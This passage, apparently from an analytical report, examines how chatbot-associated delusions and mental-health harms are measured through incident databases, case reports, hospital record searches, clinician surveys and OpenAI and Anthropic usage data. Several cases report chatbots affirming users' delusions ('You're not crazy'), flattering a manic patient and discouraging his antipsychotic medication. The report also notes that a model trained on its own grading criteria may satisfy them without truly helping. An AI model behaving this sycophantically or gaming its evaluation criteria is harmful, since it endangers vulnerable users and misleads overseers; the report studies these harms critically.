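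Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on the messages himself, months after the conversations in May, and reports that the tools repeatedly flagged them. His result shows that OpenAI could have detected the pattern, and the Times's later reporting suggests that it wasn't looking for it at the time. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

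### Which cases become stories

Brooks was an unusually good subject for a newspaper story. He had kept everything, he had recovered enough to explain it, he agreed to the use of his name, and a friend and a therapist were willing to talk. His story was also new, and someone who came forward later with a similar one would have had more trouble interesting an editor, however badly the experience had hurt them.

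People who still believe what a chatbot told them don't see anything to complain about. Michigan Public describes a man named James who was still convinced he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the Brooks article. A few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." Without the article, he might never have appeared in any record of harm.

Reporters also use their stories to look for more cases. In an article about a man whose friend had such delusions, 404 Media asks readers who have experienced "AI psychosis" to get in touch. Brooks, who heard from people whose relatives had similar experiences, joined a support group and later helped find participants for the 19-log study.

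Researchers sometimes build on the published cases. *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes a study in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases, to map the kinds of conversation in which chatbots do harm. Pataranutaporn presented the study as a first step in the absence of better data. The simulations can vary the 18 cases in many ways, but they are unlikely to include a kind of harm that no reporter had come across.

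### How a story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors review it before it becomes an entry. The database covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that if several outlets cover the same event, the editors combine their reports into one incident. English and Chinese articles about Wan's death should therefore count as one incident.

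In November 2026 the database's front page displayed these five entries:

| Incident | Event | Linked source |
|---|---|---|
| 1814 | Wan's death after she reduced her medication | New York Times investigation |
| 1812 | A student's alleged use of Gemini on a school laptop to plan suicide | Reuters story about her parents' lawsuit |
| 1811 | Mistaken arrests in San Diego after a licence-plate camera match | Local news story |
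| 1801 | An apparently AI-assisted draft conviction in Cali, Colombia | Bulletin of Colombian Supreme Court rulings |
| 1798 | Alleged AI impersonation of executives to defraud companies of about $129 million | Guardian story about an indictment |

The titles of incidents 1814 and 1812 both contain the word "allegedly", but the evidence behind them differs greatly. Reporters had Wan's complete log and a medical examiner's finding, whereas the Reuters story reports what two parents claim in a lawsuit. A reader who wants to know which entries rest on checked facts has to open the sources one by one. The Colombian entry shows that the database reaches beyond the English-language press, although the entry's source is a long legal bulletin in which most of the rulings have nothing to do with AI.

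Merging duplicates also doesn't settle how much harm one incident should cover. Wan's death is one entry, and so is a fraud with victims around the world. Booth cites an estimate that in early 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. An editor could reasonably record all of these images as one incident, or record a separate incident for each woman who came forward.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on software to find and classify news stories. Li and colleagues left the monitor out of their study of 499 incidents because it is automated and defines an incident more broadly. Nearly all the entries on suicide and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues found in the monitor were duplicates or general articles.

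### Harm to people who never used the system

Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system themselves, whereas stories like those of Brooks and Wan give the impression that AI mostly harms its own users. Malicious use was the most common cause, appearing in 198 incidents. Many of these involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). For example, criminals imitated executives to defraud their companies, and people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge.

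These victims have no chatbot conversation to release, so collections of transcripts don't include them. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself may not know which program made it. According to Booth, more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta, which owns both platforms, but don't identify the tools used in the scams.

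The finding describes reported harms, and Li and colleagues warn that their data probably do not represent the scope or frequency of real-world harms. They suspect that deepfake impersonations are over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand, and that unauthorised use of AI at work or in studies is under-reported because people hide it. They also note that databases tend to miss some slow harms, such as isolation and psychological addiction, which may fall largely on users. If those harms are common, the true balance of harm between users and bystanders could be quite different from the reported one.

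An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to generative AI, which makes text, images, audio or video. That is plausible, since a convincing fake is useful mainly for deceiving someone else. But the earlier team used language models to classify incidents, while Li's team classified them by hand, which could explain part of the difference.

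### What a rising count can mean

Booth writes that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton attributes part of the increase to greater media scrutiny. He adds that journalists cover only some incidents, that people submit only some of the stories to the database, and that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms".

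The chance that a harm is reported, the last term in the first chapter's identity, therefore depends on whether a journalist writes about the harm, someone submits the story, and an editor accepts it. If the number of users grows by 20% and that chance grows by 25%, the count rises by 50% (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5) with no change in the risk to each user. A new volunteer who submits many old stories could have a similar effect.

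The overall count also combines categories that moved in opposite directions. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports in the category that includes chatbot-related delusions rose. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. A fall is as hard to interpret as a rise. Reports of discrimination may have fallen because AI discriminated less often or because editors lost interest in the subject. Atherton worries about present harms becoming "part of the background noise".

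Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues have built a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by type of harm and severity. Sorting them this way could make trends more informative. The press is less likely to overlook a death than an offensive reply, so a count of deaths should depend less on journalists' changing interests. However, the researchers have not fully validated the tool, and its severity ratings are based on the same news reports.

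### How a Danish study became an incident

People introduce errors as they retell a case. At one point, Landymore's article names Adler instead of Brooks as the person who realised that the chatbot had been misleading him. The next few sentences make the mistake obvious, but a database entry can contain a more serious error without any surrounding text that would reveal it.

On 23 February 2026 the OECD monitor published *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, an entry about research on psychiatric patients in Denmark. It states that a study of 54,000 patients "found" that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts by reinforcing harmful beliefs. The researchers had searched the records of about 54,000 patients and identified 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed them. They said that this did not establish causation.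 The entry omits the 38, so the evidence of harm appears to come from all 54,000 patients.

A label marks the text as AI-generated, and a second machine-written passage explains why the monitor classified the study as an incident. According to this passage, chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, and the AI system's role is "pivotal". The monitor could instead have classified the study as a hazard, meaning a potential harm, or as "complementary information". None of the three categories clearly fits harm that may have happened and may have involved a chatbot, although "complementary information" would have avoided a claim about cause. The monitor works from news articles, so the exaggeration may have come from a journalist rather than the software.

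The entry is also a strange unit to count, because it combines the differing experiences of 38 patients, which took place at different times, into a single event in February 2026, when the news came out. A note on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD, but someone who downloads thousands of entries to plot a trend is unlikely to check the study behind each one.

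## What can clinicians establish about patients who use chatbots?

The 38 Danish patients behind that OECD entry were all in the care of psychiatric staff who examined them and kept notes. Most people in an incident database have no such record. Clinicians can diagnose the illness, ask about earlier episodes and family history, test for drugs or infection, and see whether the patient recovers. Chat logs and news stories usually lack this information.

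Clinicians can take a careful history, which matters because a press report that someone had no mental illness may only mean that nobody looked for it. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) lists things a reporter could easily miss, including lost sleep, a recent trauma, prescribed stimulants and caffeine. But clinicians rarely see what the chatbot wrote, and they never meet the people who don't seek care.

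### Ms. A's two episodes

Pierre and colleagues, psychiatrists in San Francisco, describe a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms. A. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had no history of mania or psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions or hallucinations).

Ms. A. started using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night giving ChatGPT details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that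 "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors paused the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs. The delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

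Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which now used GPT-5 and was, she found, "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time she spent three days in hospital.

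After reading the logs from before the patient's first admission, Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in her delusions. They acknowledge that her second episode arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, so its role in the first may have been more coincidental than causal.

Neither inference is secure. The psychiatrists don't say whether they read the logs from before the second admission, and a delusion that has formed once may return with less encouragement. Ms. A had resumed heavy chatbot use, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep, so her relapse is a poor test of the effect of returning to a chatbot. The logs do show that in the hours before she entered hospital, ChatGPT supplied ideas and reassurance that fitted her delusions.

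### A poisoning without a transcript

In the best-known medical case, doctors could explain the illness but never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a 60-year-old man came to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. For three months he had replaced the table salt (sodium chloride) in his diet with sodium bromide bought online. Long exposure to bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that can produce psychiatric symptoms.

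The Jerusalem Post reports that he explained the diet only as he improved over several days of treatment. Psychiatric Times (2025) adds that his doctors had not suspected bromism from his laboratory results until they knew about the exposure. They therefore needed his account to make the diagnosis, and at first he was too ill to give it.

The evidence that bromide made the man ill is strong, since bromide is a known poison and his blood results fit. The evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it depends on his memory. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, state that they had no access to his chat log. They inferred from the dates which versions of ChatGPT he might have used, then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and the answer included bromide. This makes his account plausible, but their question may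 have differed from his.

Whether ChatGPT's answer was reasonable depends on how he worded his question. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes the doctors' view that what he had read about swapping chloride for bromide was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". If so, ChatGPT may have given a reasonable answer about chemistry that he then applied to his diet. If he had asked about food, the same answer would have been dangerous. The AI Incident Database's title for the case, which describes ChatGPT as "reportedly" suggesting bromide and the suggestion as "leading to" his hospitalisation, leaves out the possibility that he misapplied the answer.

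### When doctors have both the patient and the log

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London patient who gave his doctors a transcript. He was in his thirties and had taken about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights. ChatGPT told him that he had "a billion-pound brain" when he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire.

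The doctors considered the drugs the more likely cause of the patient's mania and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The conversation began after he had taken the drugs. Nothing in it shows him asking ChatGPT to be so supportive, but he might have done so in another chat that the doctors didn't see.

The transcript is better evidence about his treatment. In the emergency department he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, citing the chatbot's advice, and the transcript confirms that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking it. But he refused the drug again during a later hospital stay, after agreeing to restrictions on his chatbot use, so he may have had his own reasons from the start.

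Clinicians can also follow a patient long enough to revise their first impression. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital after a week without sleep, with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her phone contained thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over three months, including replies suggesting she had supernatural powers. She also had a family history of mood disorder, had been drinking energy drinks and probably had a virus. Her mania cleared within three weeks, but about two months after she first came to hospital she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The diagnosis makes an underlying illness much more likely, although the chatbot could still have helped set off the first episode or made it worse.

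### What patients don't mention

The girl's doctors learned about the chatbot because her parents had confiscated her phone. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis had improved little after six weeks on medication. His parents, too, were the ones who reported that he had become secretive and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. An adult who lives alone may have nobody who can tell a clinician about their chatbot use. It can also go unmentioned in regular therapy, as it did with Sophie Rottenberg before her death.

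Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, review what researchers know about this silence. The best figure comes from a national US survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody. The 63.3% figure is therefore probably based on around 200 people.

The survey didn't ask whether users had hidden their chatbot use from a doctor, and many of them may not have had a doctor to tell. But users were more likely than non-users to have discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months, with odds 1.89 times as high after adjustment. Some users therefore probably discussed their mental health with a doctor without mentioning the chatbot.

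Patients may not tell a clinician that they use a chatbot, because they fear being judged or see no reason to mention an app they use every day. Kahlon and colleagues note that intake interviews don't yet routinely include a question about AI. Ueda and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about AI tools for mental health, and 145 of the 511 who had ever seen a human professional felt that they had gone less often since they started using AI. Some may have needed less help, but for others, fewer visits may have given clinicians fewer chances to notice a problem.

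### Searching millions of notes

Doctors choose to write up unusual or instructive patients. Researchers can avoid this selection by searching the records of everyone a health service has treated.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University searched the records of psychiatric services in one Danish region, where staff wrote 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers separately read all 181 notes and discussed any disagreements.

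For 38 patients, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. The other categories each had fewer than five patients, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases. Another 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

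Treating 38 and 32 as a balance of harm and benefit would be a mistake. Staff write down what matters for treatment, so they may have little reason to mention that a patient gets some comfort from a chatbot. The test for harm was also broad. It included delusions about a chatbot and questions to a chatbot about suicide methods, whether or not the chatbot replied badly.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but the researchers warn against reading this as a rate of harm. Only about one patient in 430 had a note containing any of the search terms, but far more must have been using chatbots by 2025, since half were 27 or younger. Staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbot use, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini", "Replika" or "talking to an AI".

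A patient enters such a count only if several things happen in turn:

recorded cases = patients harmed × chance that staff find out × chance that they write it down × chance that the search finds the note

Suppose chatbots had harmed 500 patients. If staff learned of 20% of these cases, recorded half of those, and used one of the search terms in 80% of the records, the study would find 40 cases. Press coverage that led staff to ask more often would raise the count, just as publicity raises the number of reports in the first chapter's example.

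In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes the rise in such notes during the Danish study partly to greater awareness among staff. He also calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and he is probably right that the search missed many patients. But the 38 aren't a firm minimum, because a note can be compatible with harm even when the chatbot caused none.

### A second hospital, a different count

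In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published a larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes.

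| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients searched | 53,974 in psychiatric services | 215,712 receiving mental health care |
| Search terms | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and variant spellings | AI-related keywords |
| Type of harm | Any psychiatric problem | Psychosis only |
| Possible cases | 38 (0.070%) | 28 (0.013%) |
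| Delusions or psychosis only | 11 (0.020%) | 28 (0.013%) |

Most of the fivefold gap between the Danish rate and Vanderbilt's lower one disappears when the comparison covers only delusions and psychosis. The remaining difference could have many causes. An earlier version of the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, lists "AI" as a search keyword, so Vanderbilt's search should have caught notes the Danish search missed. But Vanderbilt's denominator may include more people with mild problems, who are less likely to become psychotic.

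Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure very different things. The 0.013% is the share of a hospital's 215,712 patients in whose notes staff recorded a link between a chatbot and psychosis over more than three years. OpenAI's figure is the share of ChatGPT users whom the company's own analysis flagged in a single week, whatever the cause. The rate among patients with psychosis must be higher than 0.013%, because they are only some of the 215,712.

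Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but staff may also ask more about recent habits during a first episode than when they already know the patient well. A first episode also doesn't mean that the person was previously healthy. Twenty-four of the 28 had received outpatient treatment before, and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and they classed it as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18.

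Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But more than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbot use and staff awareness grew over the same years, which weakens the evidence against that model.

### Asking clinicians what they have seen

In January 2026, The New York Times published an article based on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. According to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), most of the experiences were negative, although some clinicians had patients who used chatbots to practise skills or as a non-judgmental sounding board. Readers can't calculate a rate from the number of clinicians without knowing how many others the reporters approached and how many had nothing to report.

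A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento did supply a denominator, saying that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she had evaluated the previous year for violent felony charges. Even if those 30 were a random sample of such defendants, two cases would be compatible with anywhere from about 1% to 22% of them having delusions that chatbots had intensified. The cases provide almost no evidence about ordinary users, very few of whom face such charges.

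The interviews also overlap with the clinical literature, so adding up the cases from the three sources would count some people twice. The article describes a healthcare professional on ADHD medication who came to believe that her dead brother was communicating with her through "digital footprints". She is almost certainly Ms. A. A psychologist at Vanderbilt described seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, and some of them may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study.

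In April 2026 the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, ran a more systematic survey. According to *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* (Dolan, 2026), the APA invited a random sample of 22,455 licensed psychologists, of whom 19,727 remained after it removed duplicates and bounced emails. Only 1,242 of those, or 6.3%, completed the survey. Random invitations don't help much when so few people reply, because psychologists with a striking story about chatbots may have been more willing to respond.

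Among psychologists "whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots", 36% reported patients becoming dependent on a chatbot and 15% reported patients developing distorted thinking or delusions, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes the same group as psychologists whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship, and epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) also limits the figures to a subgroup of the 1,242 respondents. None of the three articles gives the subgroup's size.

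Other answers give a rough range for the subgroup's size. It should include at least the 35% of psychologists whose patients used AI as an additional therapist, and it is probably no larger than the 77% whose patients talked to them about using AI for mental health. If so, between 65 and 143 psychologists, or 5% to 12% of everyone who answered, reported distorted thinking or delusions in patients, and 13% to 28% reported dependency.

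The 15% also isn't the share of patients affected. A psychologist with one such patient counts the same as a psychologist with ten, and someone who sees many patients is more likely to meet at least one. If a share p of chatbot-using patients develop delusions, and each psychologist sees n of these patients, then

share of psychologists with at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The same 15% could therefore arise from very different levels of risk:

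| Chatbot-using patients per psychologist | Share of those patients affected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 40 | 0.4% |

The calculation wrongly assumes that all patients are at equal risk and that psychologists notice every case. But it shows how misleading a trend in such surveys could be. If each psychologist went from 10 chatbot-using patients to 20, the share of psychologists who had seen a case would rise from 15% to 28% with no change in the risk to each patient.

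The APA also asked the psychologists for opinions, which are easy to confuse with observations. When 97% of them said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, they were judging what chatbots could do, and many of them have presumably never seen it happen.

Small differences in wording can make a clinician survey hard to use. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* covers a poll of about 95 members of a professional society in early 2026. The question was whether they had treated cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, but the summary reports that a third had "encountered" someone using AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague. The question as printed is probably the better guide to what the result means, since a third would be strangely low for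 mere use when 77% of the APA's psychologists reported it a few months later.

Practitioners in a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists reported seeing 49% more patients using AI for support over the previous 12 months (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). Practitioners can count only the patients they know about, so some of the increase may come from patients who were already using chatbots and have started to talk about it.

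### Putting the log next to the medical record

Most of the 19 donated chat logs came without medical information, while the Danish and Vanderbilt researchers had medical records but no chat logs. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes a project at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford University that would combine the two. The team, which includes two of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, planned to start in 2026 by comparing patients' logs with their histories and treatment records.

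Karthik Sarma illustrates the problem with a patient who takes a lot of showers when he is becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not a cause of it. Heavy chatbot use might likewise be a symptom. It might also set off psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or bring it on sooner or make it worse in someone already prone to it.

Dated logs and dated medical records could help separate these possibilities. If a patient's messages multiplied only after relatives had noticed strange behaviour, the chatbot is unlikely to have started the illness, though it could still have made it worse. If heavy use came first, a chatbot effect becomes more plausible, but sleeplessness or early mania could have produced both the heavy use and the psychosis. The researchers do not appear to have published any results yet.

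## What can AI companies' own usage data measure?

The researchers in San Francisco and at Stanford depend on individual patients for chat logs. AI companies already hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, including people who never complain, never see a clinician, or still believe what a chatbot told them. These conversations, along with safety flags and users' ratings, make up a company's usage data, also called telemetry. This data includes the denominator that press cases and donated logs lack. But the public usually sees only a percentage the company calculates from it, and several choices its staff make in calculating it can change the result.

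### From a conversation to a percentage

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample exchange in which a frightened user describes a vessel hovering above the house and planes that steal the user's thoughts and insert new ones. Much has to happen before a conversation like this is counted in a statistic.

Analysts first choose which conversations to examine. OpenAI's percentages cover users who were active in a given week. They can miss people just when they are most ill, because someone hospitalized for delusions without a phone isn't active that week. Ms. A., who spent seven days in a psychiatric hospital, might have been missed this way.

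The analysts also need to define what they are counting. OpenAI has written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. Its mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions", but the percentage it published covers only possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The message about stolen thoughts would probably qualify. Allan Brooks's belief in his world-changing formula might not, although it took up three weeks of his life.

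A classifier then applies the definition, and people check a sample of its labels, ideally including some for conversations it did not flag.

Finally, the analysts add up the flags by message, conversation or user. OpenAI does not say in its post how many flagged messages it takes for a user to be counted. If one is enough, people who write a lot are more likely to be counted by mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Someone who sends 20 messages in a week then has a 0.02% chance of a false flag that week, while someone who sends 1,500, as Bowen Wan did, has a chance of about 1.5%. Heavy users would appear to be in more trouble than light users even if both groups were equally well.

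### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of conversation:

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of an emergency) | 0.01% (same definition) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (possibly heightened) | 0.03% (same definition) |

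ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even small percentages represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user figures to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Adding the three rows would count some people more than once, because one user can show several kinds of sign.

The suicide row uses a broader definition for messages than for users, so the ratio of the two figures wouldn't mean much. For psychosis and mania, the definitions match. If both figures come from the same flags, the average number of flagged messages per flagged user is one-seventh of the average user's total messages. At 21 messages a week for the average user, that would be three flagged messages. The user count therefore probably includes many people with only a few worrying messages, and it counts them the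 same as someone who has been writing about a delusion day and night.

The flags mark possible signs in what users write, regardless of their cause or how well the chatbot replied, so these figures are not a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI notes that mental health symptoms are "universally present in human societies".

The company also warns that the numbers come from an initial analysis, that the conversations are difficult to detect and measure, and that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. Future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

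Researchers writing in 2026, including Mengesha and colleagues and the Vanderbilt team, still relied on the October 2025 percentages. The number of users had grown to more than 900 million a week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Multiplying the old 0.07% by 900 million gives 630,000 people instead of 560,000, but nobody has measured the extra 70,000, which comes entirely from the growth in users.

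### How small errors can produce the whole figure

When a condition is rare, almost everyone the classifier examines is a non-case, so even a very low rate of false alarms can produce a large share of the flags. The flagged rate is the sum of the cases it catches and the non-cases it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Specificity is the share of non-cases that the classifier correctly leaves alone, just as sensitivity is the share of true cases that it catches. Solving for prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

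true prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 500 of a million users are true cases, a classifier with 80% sensitivity catches 400 of them. If its specificity is 99.97%, it also flags 0.03% of the other 999,500 users, or about 300 people. The total is about 700, or 0.07% of users, and more than four in ten of those flagged are false alarms. If the specificity were 99.93% and there were no true cases, the classifier would still flag 0.07% of the million users, or 700 people.

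An outsider who knows only that a company flagged 700 users per million can't tell these situations apart, or rule out several others:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.93% | 0 |
| 80% | 99.95% | 250 |
| 80% | 99.97% | 500 |
| 80% | 99.99% | 750 |
| 40% | 99.99% | 1,500 |

The real number could therefore be well above or well below OpenAI's figure. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But the post doesn't give the system's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct the figure.

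Measuring specificity this precisely would take a great deal of work. If experts labelled 10,000 harmless users' conversations, they would expect about three false alarms if specificity were 99.97% and seven if it were 99.93%, and chance alone could easily hide that difference. Even finding no false alarms among 1,000 harmless users would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, four times the published figure.

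There is a cheaper way to deal with false alarms. Clinicians can read a few hundred of the flagged conversations and work out the classifier's precision, the share of flags that are right. Then

true prevalence = flagged rate × precision / sensitivity

In the example, precision is 400 out of 700, or 57%. Multiplying the 0.07% of users flagged by this precision and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives the true rate of 0.05%. Sensitivity is still hard to measure because the classifier missed only 100 true cases among 999,300 unflagged users, so a checker would have to review about 10,000 of them at random to find one. Checkers could save time by focusing on conversations that were almost flagged, but they would still miss people whose delusions look nothing like the ones in the guidelines.

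The correction also can't fix a poor definition. A "true case" here is someone whose messages an expert would label as showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. This definition may include people who are writing fiction or joking, and it may miss people with severe psychosis who ask ChatGPT only about unrelated things, such as recipes.

### Did ChatGPT's replies improve?

OpenAI published its figures when it announced that ChatGPT had become safer. It estimated from recent live traffic that replies falling short of its own guidelines had become 65% less common in conversations about mental health and about suicide, and about 80% less common in conversations that suggested emotional reliance. The mental health comparison is with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025.

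OpenAI reports relative reductions without giving the rates behind them. A 65% fall could take bad replies from 40% to 14%, which would still be a serious problem, or from 2% to 0.7%, which would be a small one.

OpenAI also ran two kinds of test on conversations that it had chosen because they were difficult. In one, an automated grader compared the new model with the previous GPT-5. In the other, clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The fall in undesired replies differs a lot between methods:

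| | Live traffic | Automated grader | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The grader's percentages are calculated from OpenAI's published scores. For example, the share of replies on psychosis and mania that met the guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians saw the smallest improvement in all three rows. GPT-4o may have done better on these conversations than the first GPT-5, which would leave less room to improve, or the clinicians may have been stricter than the grader.

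OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may learn to satisfy the written criteria, for example by mentioning a helpline at the right moment, without being equally helpful in ways the criteria leave out. The clinicians can notice this, which is a reason to take them more seriously. But they were not independent, since they came from a network that OpenAI had assembled and whose work included writing ideal replies.

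The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was good in 71–77% of cases, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. If each clinician rejected about half of the replies, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.42 to 0.54. Each category had more than 500 replies, so random disagreements should largely cancel out, but errors the clinicians shared would not.

The 71–77% figure applies to judgments about ChatGPT's replies. It does not measure how accurately OpenAI identifies users with signs of psychosis, so it can't replace the missing sensitivity and specificity figures.

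### A week of conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has allowed a more detailed look at its data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Clio, a tool that summarises groups of conversations so that researchers needn't read individual chats.

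The study is about disempowerment, which happens when a conversation leads users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The category closest to AI-associated delusions is "reality distortion potential". The researchers call it severe when the chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information, so a confident fabrication unrelated to delusions could also qualify.

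One Claude model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million, as having severe reality distortion potential. OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% counts users, not conversations. The researchers calculate that at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations.

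Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because there are only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe conversations, which matter most here. Rating a conversation "severe" when a human found it moderate also counts as a success by this standard, although it would inflate the 0.076% figure.

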